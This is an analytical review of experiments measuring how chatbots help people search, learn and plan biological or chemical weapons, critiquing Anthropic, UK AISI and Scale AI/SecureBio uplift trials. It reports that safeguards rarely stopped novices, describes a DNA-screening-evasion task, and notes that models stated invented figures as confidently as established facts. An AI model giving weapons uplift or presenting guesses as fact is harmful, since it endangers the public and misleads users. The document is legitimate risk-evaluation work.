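*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of speed. The researchers had 90 Americans choose the better of two cars for a delivery business, five times in a row. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. The researchers randomly gave participants either a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered each query independently of earlier ones.

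For the last choice, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. It often gave the figure with the rear seats up, but the task asked for the figure with the seats down.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Elements in each query (maximum 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
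| Correct on the last choice | 93% | 47% |

The elements were the two cars, the two measurements and the calculation. People using the search engine typically looked up one or two of these at a time, while people using the model often asked the whole question at once. This roughly halved the time they took, without reducing their accuracy on the first four choices.

On the last choice, 27 of the 51 people using the model picked the wrong car. All 27 had received a wrong answer, and none asked again about the figure, although it was suspiciously small for such a large car. Eleven people sent four or more queries and all chose correctly, but every answer they received was right, so the extra queries had not helped them find an error. Afterwards, people using the model and people using the search engine rated their results equally reliable.

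When a project depends on many facts, one question that the model often gets wrong can cancel its advantage on the others. Suppose someone needs ten correct answers, each independent of the others, and the success rates match those in this experiment. If all ten questions are like the first four choices, the chance of getting every answer right is 0.953¹⁰, or 62%, with the model and 0.923¹⁰, or 45%, with the search engine. If one of the ten is like the last choice, the chance falls to 30% with the model but stays at 45% with the search engine. The small difference on the first four choices was not statistically significant, so the model's advantage there may not be real. The reversal depends mainly on the last choice, where the difference was large.

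A second experiment, with 120 people, tested whether a warning would help. Everyone used a model, this time GPT-3, and for some of them the tool highlighted in red any figure to which the model had assigned a low probability. On a difficult choice, 26% of people without highlighting were correct, compared with 53% of those with red highlighting alone and 58% of those whose tool also marked high-probability figures in green. Most of the improvement came from people who saw the warning and asked a follow-up question, so they were evidently willing to check when they had a reason. Search results often provide a reason, such as a named publisher or a conflicting page.

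### Learning from summaries and from links

People may learn less from an answer, even an accurate one, than from an hour of reading. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*).

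The people using ChatGPT might have received worse information, so the second experiment held the information constant. Its 1,979 participants could each type one query, and all received the same material, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries, to rule out differences between the companies' products as an explanation.

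Across the experiments, people who used summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more similar across people. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that in another experiment, 1,501 evaluators who did not know how the writers had researched the topic rated the advice based on summaries as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people learn partly by finding sources and fitting them together, which a summary does for them.

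They suggest that chatbots may therefore be less useful than web search for procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. If so, a novice who relied on a chatbot would be poorly prepared when a practical task went wrong. But the participants only wrote about gardening and did not have to grow anything. Some of the measures also matter more for giving advice than for carrying out a task. Someone following an established method does not need original ideas, and a short list of correct steps can be more useful than a long and varied one. Hedrih adds that participants were paid the same however good their advice was, so they had little reason to go beyond the first answer.

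### Newer models and chatbots with web access

The car experiment and the study by Bean and colleagues both used models that are now old, and the model in the car experiment could not search the web. But web access alone does not seem to remove the problems. Melumad and Yun found shallower learning even when the chatbot's summaries came with live web links. In the medical study, Command R+ searched the internet before it answered, and its users did no better than users of the other models.

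*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, found neither the time saving nor the loss of depth. In the study, 194 people researched one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on gpt-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Each person listed arguments for and against before and after the research. The researchers counted the new arguments, which is close to a direct measure of coverage, and scored how well people explained their own position. They had predicted that chatbot users would do worse on both measures, but found no significant difference on either. Chatbot users spent longer on the task than search engine users.

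The study could have missed a modest difference because it had fewer than 200 participants, many of whom probably knew the main arguments already. But larger trials have also found that people learn similar amounts from the two tools. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran trials with 2,858 people in the UK. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body where several of the researchers work, reports that knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount with a chatbot as with internet search, even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, compared ChatGPT with Google on US crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned about as much from either, although those who used ChatGPT better understood what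 they had read.

These studies used questions about well-documented public issues, where a few minutes of searching finds good material. They suggest that using a chatbot doesn't inevitably lead to shallow learning. They don't show that chatbots and search engines are equally good on technical subjects, where useful material is harder to find and read.

Most people can use both chatbots and search engines, and doing so seems to be slower but more accurate. In *Search in Transition* (2026), students working on English-language test questions took about 24 minutes with chatbots, 31 with search engines and 35 with both. Students who used both had the highest accuracy, because they could check one source against the other. More careful students may also be more inclined to use both, so the tools may not explain all of the difference. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) looked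 at ordinary browsing and found that chatbot use was associated with people exploring more of the web. This is a correlation, and curious people may be quicker to take up chatbots.

### A person with weeks to spend

Participants in the main experiments worked for minutes and earned little. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, and Spatharioti and colleagues paid $4 for the car task, with no bonus for correct choices. Someone planning serious harm may have weeks and care a great deal about the result.

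A chatbot roughly halved the time it took to choose a car. Even if it did the same for a forty-hour project, such a person would gain little. The time that chatbots saved some beginners in the laboratory trial would also matter little to them. Saving time matters more if it stops the person from giving up.

How much a tool's speed matters depends on how persistent the person is. Suppose someone has a 2% chance of giving up in each hour of work. If a faster tool cuts a task from forty hours to twenty, their chance of lasting to the end rises from 45% (0.98⁴⁰) to 67%. For someone with only a 0.1% chance of giving up each hour, it rises from 96% to 98%. A faster tool would therefore help easily discouraged people much more than determined ones.

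None of these experiments ran long enough to test whether chatbots help people persist through weeks of frustrating work. In the medical study, 101 people dropped out after starting, at about the same rate with and without a model, but the study was only a short paid survey. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, an investment experiment with 374 people, those with a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to remain invested. This gives some support to the idea that chatbots keep people going, and a chatbot may also encourage people to start something they would otherwise have avoided. However, staying invested takes no effort, so the experiment provides little evidence about persistence through repeated failure.

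Weeks of spare time should also reduce errors by letting a person check answers, but only if the person knows what to check, and a novice often does not. The car buyers who went wrong had time left and could have made up to ten searches for each choice, but most stopped after one because nothing made them doubt the answer.

The car experiment probably exaggerates how much a wrong answer would harm a motivated person. Its participants had either a model or a search engine, whereas the model groups in the RAND and OpenAI studies had both. The car experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing search with a chatbot, but the risk from a chatbot depends on what it adds to search. A determined person would use both and would be more likely to find a contradiction.

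Everyday questions may also understate the gain in coverage. Many people using the search engine found web pages that already listed both measurements for both cars, so they didn't have to combine the information themselves. When the answer to a specialist question is spread across a dozen papers, there may be no such page, and a model that can combine the papers correctly would save a novice much more than two minutes.

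## Planning trials with stronger models, 2025 and 2026

Planning a biological attack means combining information from many specialist papers, so a capable model should help more with that than with choosing a car. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit from 2023 models. In similar trials that Anthropic ran with stronger models in 2025 and 2026, people with a model wrote clearly better plans than people with only the internet. Even the better plans contained mistakes that would have made them fail.

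### Anthropic's acquisition trials

Anthropic described one of these trials in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. A second could also use Claude Opus 4, and a third could use Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model. Both models ran without safeguards and had tools for web research and extended reasoning. Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors and calls them novices, but it does not describe their training. Consultants at Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

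| Access | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The uplift figure is the model group's average score divided by the internet-only group's. Because it compares scores rather than success rates, it does not mean that people with Opus 4 were two and a half times as likely to succeed. Every participant in the trial made at least one critical failure, a mistake serious enough to ruin the whole attempt, but Anthropic reported later in 2025 that plans written with the Claude 4 models contained substantially fewer critical failures.

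The gap of 38 percentage points contrasts sharply with RAND's result, which showed no clear difference between teams with and without a model. Anthropic attributes the contrast to progress in the models. That is probably only part of the explanation, because RAND's teams lost time to refusals and Anthropic's participants had a model that did not refuse. Comparing Claude models with each other gives better evidence, because Deloitte's updated rubric also covered an earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Uplift was 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The Sonnet 4 figure may be too low, since its group used an early version that Anthropic thought was likely less capable.

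The trial cannot settle the disagreement between the 2023 warnings because it had a two-day limit, and the internet-only group might have caught up if given another week to read. RAND's teams had up to 80 hours per person and showed no clear gap, but they used weaker models. No published trial has compared a 2025 model with the internet alone over several weeks of planning.

### A result too close to the threshold

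Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less in this trial would be acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, but Anthropic considered this too close to the lower threshold to rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. It released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, and Sonnet 4 with the ordinary ones. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, also noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process, and Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 on automated virology tasks.

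The caution was reasonable. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same score of 63% would have given an uplift of exactly 2.8. With only eight or ten people in the group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic does not define the numbers after the ± signs, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If the numbers are standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores vary, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift would run from about 1.7 to 3.7, which includes the 2.8 threshold. The interval for Sonnet 4 would run from about 1.1 to 2.5, entirely below the threshold. If the numbers are instead standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average, both intervals are much wider and include 2.8.

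The small size of the groups matters more for the decision about Sonnet 4. If a noisy result leads a company to add protections by mistake, the likely effect is some unnecessary restriction, but if it helps to justify leaving them off, a mistake could be dangerous. Anthropic had other reasons for its decision, including Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 was clearly less capable than Opus 4.

No model could have reached the upper threshold. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. If it means the difference between the two average scores, the largest possible value was 0.75. A given ratio becomes harder to reach as the comparison group's scores rise, so a fixed multiple is a poor warning threshold when people can already score well by searching.

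### Counting critical failures

Anthropic's later trials tested more highly qualified people. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners, describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no expertise in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recreating a virus from synthetic DNA. The procedure is difficult but already published, so the trial tested whether a model helps people use information that a search engine could also find.

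Graders marked the protocols on a 96-point rubric that included 18 checks for critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

| Group | Size | Days allowed | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 4 | 5.6 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 3 | 6.6 |
| Internet and Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 3 | 4.3 |
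| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | | 4.0 |

Six more people had only the internet. Anthropic says that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than this group. This is the most important comparison in the trial, but Anthropic reports it in the least detail, showing the internet-only result in a chart without giving a figure in the text. The earlier trial of Opus 4.5 had its own internet-only group of 11 people.

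No participant wrote a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6, and all but two protocols had at least four. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be a notable result, and no model's average was close to that.

A count of critical failures shows when a model has fixed one of several serious problems in a plan, which RAND's single viability score does not. It also shows fatal mistakes in high-scoring protocols, since a protocol could earn most of the 96 points and still be useless.

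However, the count can mislead readers about how close a plan is to working. If each of the 18 checks had the same chance of failure, independently of the others, an average of 6.6 failures would give a (1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸, or about 0.03%, chance of passing all 18. The chance would be about 0.7% with an average of 4.3 and 15% with 1.8. Going from 6.6 to 4.3 would then multiply the chance of a flawless protocol by 27 but leave it below 1%, while going from 4.3 to 1.8 would add far more successes. Real mistakes are not independent, because nearly everyone gets some steps wrong, and if every participant failed the same two checks, the chance would be zero whatever the average. The calculation shows only that equal reductions in the count can differ greatly in importance.

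A critical failure in a written protocol is not always final in practice, because graders mark the protocol once, while someone in a laboratory can notice that a step has failed and try to fix it. But Anthropic points out that even experts would find a perfect protocol very hard to carry out.

The differences between the models are less certain than the averages suggest. People with Opus 4.6 made an average of 1.0 more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5, though the newer model is unlikely to have been worse at biology. The groups contained different people, and those with Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. If such differences between groups can produce a gap of 1.0 in favor of the older model, they could also account for much of the gap of 1.3 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5. The larger gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is more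 convincing because both groups had three days.

Mythos Preview, working alone and with more tools, averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. In the medical study, members of the public had done much worse than the models they consulted. The biologists came closer to the model's performance, perhaps because they could describe the problem properly and judge the answers, but they don't seem to have added much to it. The comparison is tentative because the model made only five attempts alone.

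### Plans for a catastrophe

The second trial in the Mythos Preview card set a more open-ended task. Ten PhD-level biologists, again without weapons expertise, had up to 16 hours with the model to write a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. Several outside experts independently graded each plan. Anthropic would have considered even one plan a notable result if it was credible, relied heavily on the model's help and stood out from what earlier models had made possible.

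The graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and experts found technical gaps even in the best ones. Overall, the graders thought the results were much like those from earlier models.

Anthropic describes no internet-only group for this trial. "Uplift" here means the graders' opinion of how much the model had contributed, not a measured difference between two groups. Experts can often recognise a good idea in a plan, but they cannot know whether its writer would have found it in a journal without the model. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the plans were flawed, but weak evidence about how much the model helped.

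The graders also noticed that when a participant proposed an idea that could not work, the model sometimes developed it in detail without questioning it. This weakens the argument that a chatbot might have corrected the apparent mistake of Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist, because it might instead have helped him develop it.

More than a dozen specialists who tested Mythos Preview separately had a similar complaint, that it tended to suggest complicated approaches over simple ones and stated guesses as confidently as established facts. But they found it good at summarising research across several fields, and the median expert said it saved meaningful time. Several experts independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that they might have this impression partly because people struggle to spot errors outside their own field. If so, asking novices how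 much a model helped them would exaggerate its value. Unlike the novices, the specialists could usually work with the model to reach a plan they considered largely feasible, which suggests that it added to expertise more than it replaced it.

### The trials of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, covers two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for the public, while Mythos 5 is for a few approved partners. The card includes one new trial with an internet-only group, in which PhD-level chemists worked independently on plans for a novel chemical weapon, seven with the model and three with only the internet.

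Anthropic reports that the model provided "significant uplift" over the internet-only group, and that the help was mostly moderate. It calls the participants non-experts, meaning that they did not specialise in weapons, so the result is weak evidence about people without a chemistry degree. Some of the plans were plausible in theory, but they depended on untested physics, and the model could not provide a method for production at the required scale.

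A comparison group of three can in principle be enough to detect a difference. If all three chemists without the model had scored below all seven with it, chance would produce that ranking only once in 120 times. But Anthropic gives no scores and does not say whether "significant" refers to a statistical test, so readers can't tell how clear the difference was.

The chemistry testers also found that the model gave numerical results with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them. They could only tell which by recalculating the numbers. The car buyers who trusted a wrong figure had the same problem, although a trained chemist is much better able to notice it.

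Anthropic repeated the catastrophe exercise with five teams of three. Each team had a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models, roughly the mix that RAND had used in 2023. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the plan, with the least help on acquisition and production. Close examination found critical gaps in every plan. All five teams chose the same broad class of agent, which might be because the model steered them there or because the choice was obvious. A team without the model would have helped to show which, but Anthropic does not mention one.

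Anthropic considered a harmless exercise its strongest evidence that a model could replace rare expertise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

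Anthropic's reading is plausible, but every team had the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. There were also very few teams. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Specialists with a modest real advantage could also have lost.

The graders also estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, with individual guesses ranging from 40 to 95 days. The teams finished it in the equivalent of two. If the graders' average is right, that is a 36-fold saving, far more than the halving of time in the car experiment. Saving months of work could matter even to a patient person.

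### The UK government's protocol result

The strongest published result for people without scientific training comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some using leading models and others with only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The interval is well above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The report draws on two years of government testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

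Readers can easily mistake odds for probability. Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely". The Institute's figure is an odds ratio, which approximates the increase in probability only if success with the internet alone was rare. The Institute doesn't give the two success rates or the size of the groups alongside it, and readers can't calculate the increase in probability from the odds ratio alone.

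| Success rate with the internet alone | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The first row would mean that the task remained very hard for non-experts even with a model, and the last that half of them could already do it by searching the web. The published figure is consistent with both situations, which call for different responses.

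The Institute judged feasibility by scoring protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It checked the scoring by having scientists carry out selected protocols in a laboratory. The report mentions these checks in connection with protocols generated by AI models. It does not say that anyone carried out the protocols written by the non-experts, although Transformer's article gives the impression that the Institute tested the finding in a laboratory.

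The Institute's result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Some of the non-experts evidently wrote protocols that the Institute considered feasible, while none of the trained biologists in Anthropic's trial wrote a complete one, even with a newer model. The two tasks sound similar, but the viruses may have differed in difficulty, and Anthropic's 18 checks may be stricter than the Institute's pass mark. A protocol can include every essential component and still get one wrong. Without the two rubrics, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

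Both results point in the same direction, and the Institute does not sell a chatbot. Its finding is the best reason to think that the uplift in Anthropic's trials does not come merely from how one company tests its own models. The Institute also found that models had become better than experts at answering written troubleshooting questions.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has a reasonable motive for keeping its rubrics private, because a list of the 18 mistakes that would ruin a virus protocol would also show people what to avoid. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic says that it withholds some thresholds and results for this reason but shares its full assessment with the outside organisations that test its models before release. Those organisations can check the work, but other readers have to trust the scores.

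Anthropic's accounts of its acquisition and protocol trials leave out individual scores, whether participants were randomly assigned, and whether grading was blind. Publishing these details would be harmless. If the graders knew who had used Claude, their expectations could have affected the marks. Random assignment matters especially in groups this small, where two or three unusually able people can raise an average by several points.

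Anthropic has reasons to want either a low or a high score. A low score lets it release a model with fewer restrictions, while a high one advertises the model's capability and supports the company's warnings about AI. Outside graders reduce the risk of biased marking, but they do not control the choice of task, the thresholds or what the company publishes. The Opus 4 result led Anthropic to accept stricter safeguards, which makes that result harder to dismiss as convenient.

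Few other developers have published comparable trials. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, looked for such trials with human participants at seven companies. It found one, Anthropic's acquisition trial, and none from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI and Meta had published comparisons in 2024, so the count presumably covers only the companies' more recent models. It still means that outsiders had no comparable measurement for most of the leading models of mid-2025, including DeepSeek's, which anyone can download.

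Tests that models take alone are a poor substitute for trials with human participants. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology. Once every new model scores nearly full marks, a test can no longer show which model is more dangerous. These tests also never measured what a person could do with a model.

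Anthropic's own assessments have had the same problem. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for the next version of the model, the evaluations for the most serious biological threshold have drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks". In its view, this is acceptable from a company that people trust to act responsibly, but is no basis for regulation. Larger trials with an internet-only group would give regulators firmer evidence, as long as developers also publish that group's scores.

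## Hard biology questions: novices with chatbots and novices with search

In February 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, or SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The study compared novices who had chatbots with novices who had only search on hard biology questions, which have known answers and so leave less room for graders to disagree than attack plans do. Novices with chatbots answered about 17% of the questions correctly, against about 5% for those with only search. The advantage disappeared on one long task, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

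### Two groups of novices and eight sets of questions

The study had 57 participants. Ten had no science background and answered 206 questions from six sets. Most of these ten had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, though two had studied computing. The other 47 participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program. They worked on four longer tasks from the remaining two sets.

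| Question set | What it tests | Questions or tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Problems in virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with dangerous human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Everyday research skills, such as finding facts in papers | 28 | 1.5 hours |
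| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions at the edge of human knowledge | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Rare knowledge that few specialists have | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Designing DNA and programming a laboratory robot | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design for constructing a virus, in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

The ten people without a science background switched between having chatbots and having only search from one question to the next, following a fixed rule, so an unusually able person contributed to both sides of the comparison. But what people learned from a chatbot could help them on later questions without one, which would make the measured uplift too small. On the programming tasks, the researchers compared different people, 15 on each task.

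People with chatbots could use several models at once, including Google's Gemini, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude. In 37.5% of the tasks done with chatbots, they also used a tool that searches the web and writes a long report. Every half hour, participants in both conditions gave their best answer and said how confident they were in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last check.

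The participants were novices in biology, but some had experience evaluating models and writing prompts, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. A typical beginner might get less help from the same models.

### The fourfold gain

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, like the UK AI Security Institute's 4.7. The success rates were about 5% for the internet-only group and just over 17% for the group with models, so people with models were right roughly three and a half times as often. If the internet-only rate was exactly 5%, the interval implies that people with models succeeded between 12% and 27% of the time.

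The success rates come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and between questions. The plain averages on individual sets were mostly higher.

| Set or task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, dividing a gene into fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| ABC-Bench, getting DNA orders past safety screening | 0% | 0% |
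| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The largest gap was on the gene fragment task, but few people attempted it. If the researchers marked it pass or fail, the scores would be consistent with seven of nine people passing with models and one of six passing without.

Nobody scored on the screening task, the one most directly about defeating a safety measure. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes the three tasks, reports that every model tested working alone with software tools beat the median expert on all three. Chatbot access did not give these novices the same ability.

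The gain also appeared under more lenient marking. Three of the sets have questions with several correct options, and a participant who missed one correct option got no credit. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many options each person would have had to add or remove to get the answer right. By this measure, people with models were closer to the right answer at every half-hourly check.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post drafted with AI help, objects that the multiplier stops sounding impressive once the reader sees the low success rates. By the adjusted figures, people with models still got more than four-fifths of the questions wrong. But specialists also find these questions hard, so a low score does not mean what it would in a school exam.

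The half-hourly answers are also relevant to the 2023 disagreement about whether people with search could catch up if they had more time. In this study they did not: internet-only scores hardly changed, while scores with models kept rising on most sets. This fits Amodei's prediction better than Soice and colleagues'. But participants had only an hour and a half for most questions and could stop when they felt stuck. The internet-only scores may have stayed flat because novices ran out of ideas, rather than because the web lacked the information.

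### Experts and models working alone

Four of the sets had scores from experts who had used the internet but no language model. Novices with models outscored these experts on three of the four, including the virology test (27.7% against 22.2%) and the human pathogen test (41.3% against 31.0%). The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test (32.5% against 25.3%).

The virology comparison tested novices and experts under different conditions. The post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the virologists answered questions in their own specialities, while the novices answered only 60 of the test's 322 questions. The two groups may therefore have faced questions of different difficulty. Also, only the novices had models. The comparison shows that a novice can get a lot of specialist knowledge from a chatbot, but not that the novice can do the rest of a specialist's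 job.

Models working alone often outscored novices who used them. The best model alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25.3% for the novices, and 63.3% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%. On the human pathogen test, the novices did about as well as the average model.

In the study of medical symptoms, much of the loss came from people describing their symptoms badly. That can't explain much of the loss here, because participants could paste the whole question into the chatbot, and about 80% asked for a direct answer at least once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many participants trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when the answers differed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

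People in this study may have lost accuracy by rejecting correct answers, whereas those in the car experiment lost it by not questioning a wrong figure. Deferring to a model works when the model is usually right, but a novice has little way of knowing when that is. Part of the gap also comes from comparing the novices with the best model on each set. The researchers could identify that model afterwards, but the participants had to choose without seeing any scores.

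Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model's 21.1%, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. The evidence is thin because only one participant answered each of the 18 questions. The novices' score fits five right answers, and the best model's is equivalent to about four.

Having a model also made people more confident, often without good reason. When participants with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally sure participants in the internet-only group. Confidence was therefore a slightly better guide to accuracy among people with models.

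Newer models answer hard biology questions considerably better. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the virology test, 56.2% on molecular biology and 64.7% on human pathogens. On each test, the model outscored every expert who had taken it. OpenAI and its competitors have released stronger models since then. Novices would probably do better with them, though perhaps not by as much as the models' own scores suggest.

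### The task that came with the paper

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models gave no clear advantage. Participants had two hours to study the published paper behind the task, then up to eleven hours to work on the task's six parts. The internet-only group averaged 58.2% and the group with models averaged 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on one part and worse on three.

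Zhang and colleagues think supplying the paper made the difference, because participants no longer had to find the right source and only had to interpret it. Scale Labs also says this probably reduced the benefit of having a model. One internet-only participant wrote that a chatbot seemed less necessary than on other tasks because there was no information to retrieve or summarise.

If they are right, much of a chatbot's help to a novice may be in finding the right document. This would partly reconcile the two predictions from 2023. A novice might search for hours without success, as Amodei's argument implies, even though everything needed was public, as Soice and colleagues feared. An attacker who already had the paper would gain much less from a chatbot than one who did not know it existed.

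Models can do this kind of searching. When the researchers gave the long task to models alone, without supplying the paper, the models consistently found the relevant literature. Tests on other questions suggest how much this step matters. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, tested models on questions that usually required a specific paper to answer. Scores were much higher when the models could use a search tool stocked with those papers.

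Models still have difficulty finding the relevant paper. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on questions about scientific figures and tables, giving them the figure itself, the whole paper or only the question. Accuracy was highest with the figure, lower with the paper and lowest when the model had to find the paper. These were tests of models, and a person with a search engine may have different difficulties.

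The participants' notes on the other sets suggest that people needed explanations as well as sources. One person working on the human pathogen test without a chatbot found material but said it was "far too complex for me to understand". Another watched an entire video course to learn how a standard program for comparing DNA sequences works. When the researchers asked people with models what kind of help had been most useful, explanations of concepts made up 35% of the responses and finding information made up 25%.

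Zhang and colleagues tentatively credit a different kind of help, the correction of serious mistakes. They estimate that models increased the share of responses containing such a correction by 37 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67. The estimate is hard to reconcile with their simpler count, in which only 17% of participants with models ever corrected a serious mistake, compared with 10% without models. A language model identified the corrections from participants' written notes, which adds another source of error.

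Refusals could also explain the result on the long task. When the researchers tested four models without participants, two refused most or all of the task, and some participants got refusals too. Only 15 people attempted the task, so chance could also have hidden a real benefit.

Two other explanations are less convincing. The participants had a technical background, but so did those on the gene fragment task, where models helped a great deal. The researchers also accidentally omitted a required section from the instructions for the last part. This makes it harder to compare people to models working alone, but it affected both groups of participants in the same way.

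The paper and the refusals are both plausible causes, and this study cannot separate them. A better test would randomly give people the paper, an unrestricted model, both or neither. If a model helps mainly by finding the source, people with only the paper should do nearly as well as people with only the model.

Even then, the result would apply mainly to tasks based on one published method. Many troubleshooting questions cannot be answered from a single paper. The virology test consists of such questions, and people with models scored more than five times as high on it as people with search. Finding sources is therefore unlikely to explain most of the overall gain.

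### What the 89.6% means

Zhang and colleagues found that safeguards did little to hold novices back. They report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information.

The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is the share of participants whose written notes did not mention trouble with safeguards. The researchers suggested topics for these notes, including times when a model was "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating", but did not specifically ask about refusals. Someone who got one refusal and switched to another model might not have thought it worth mentioning. The published percentages also fit a total of 77, with 8 reporting difficulty, but the study had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once.

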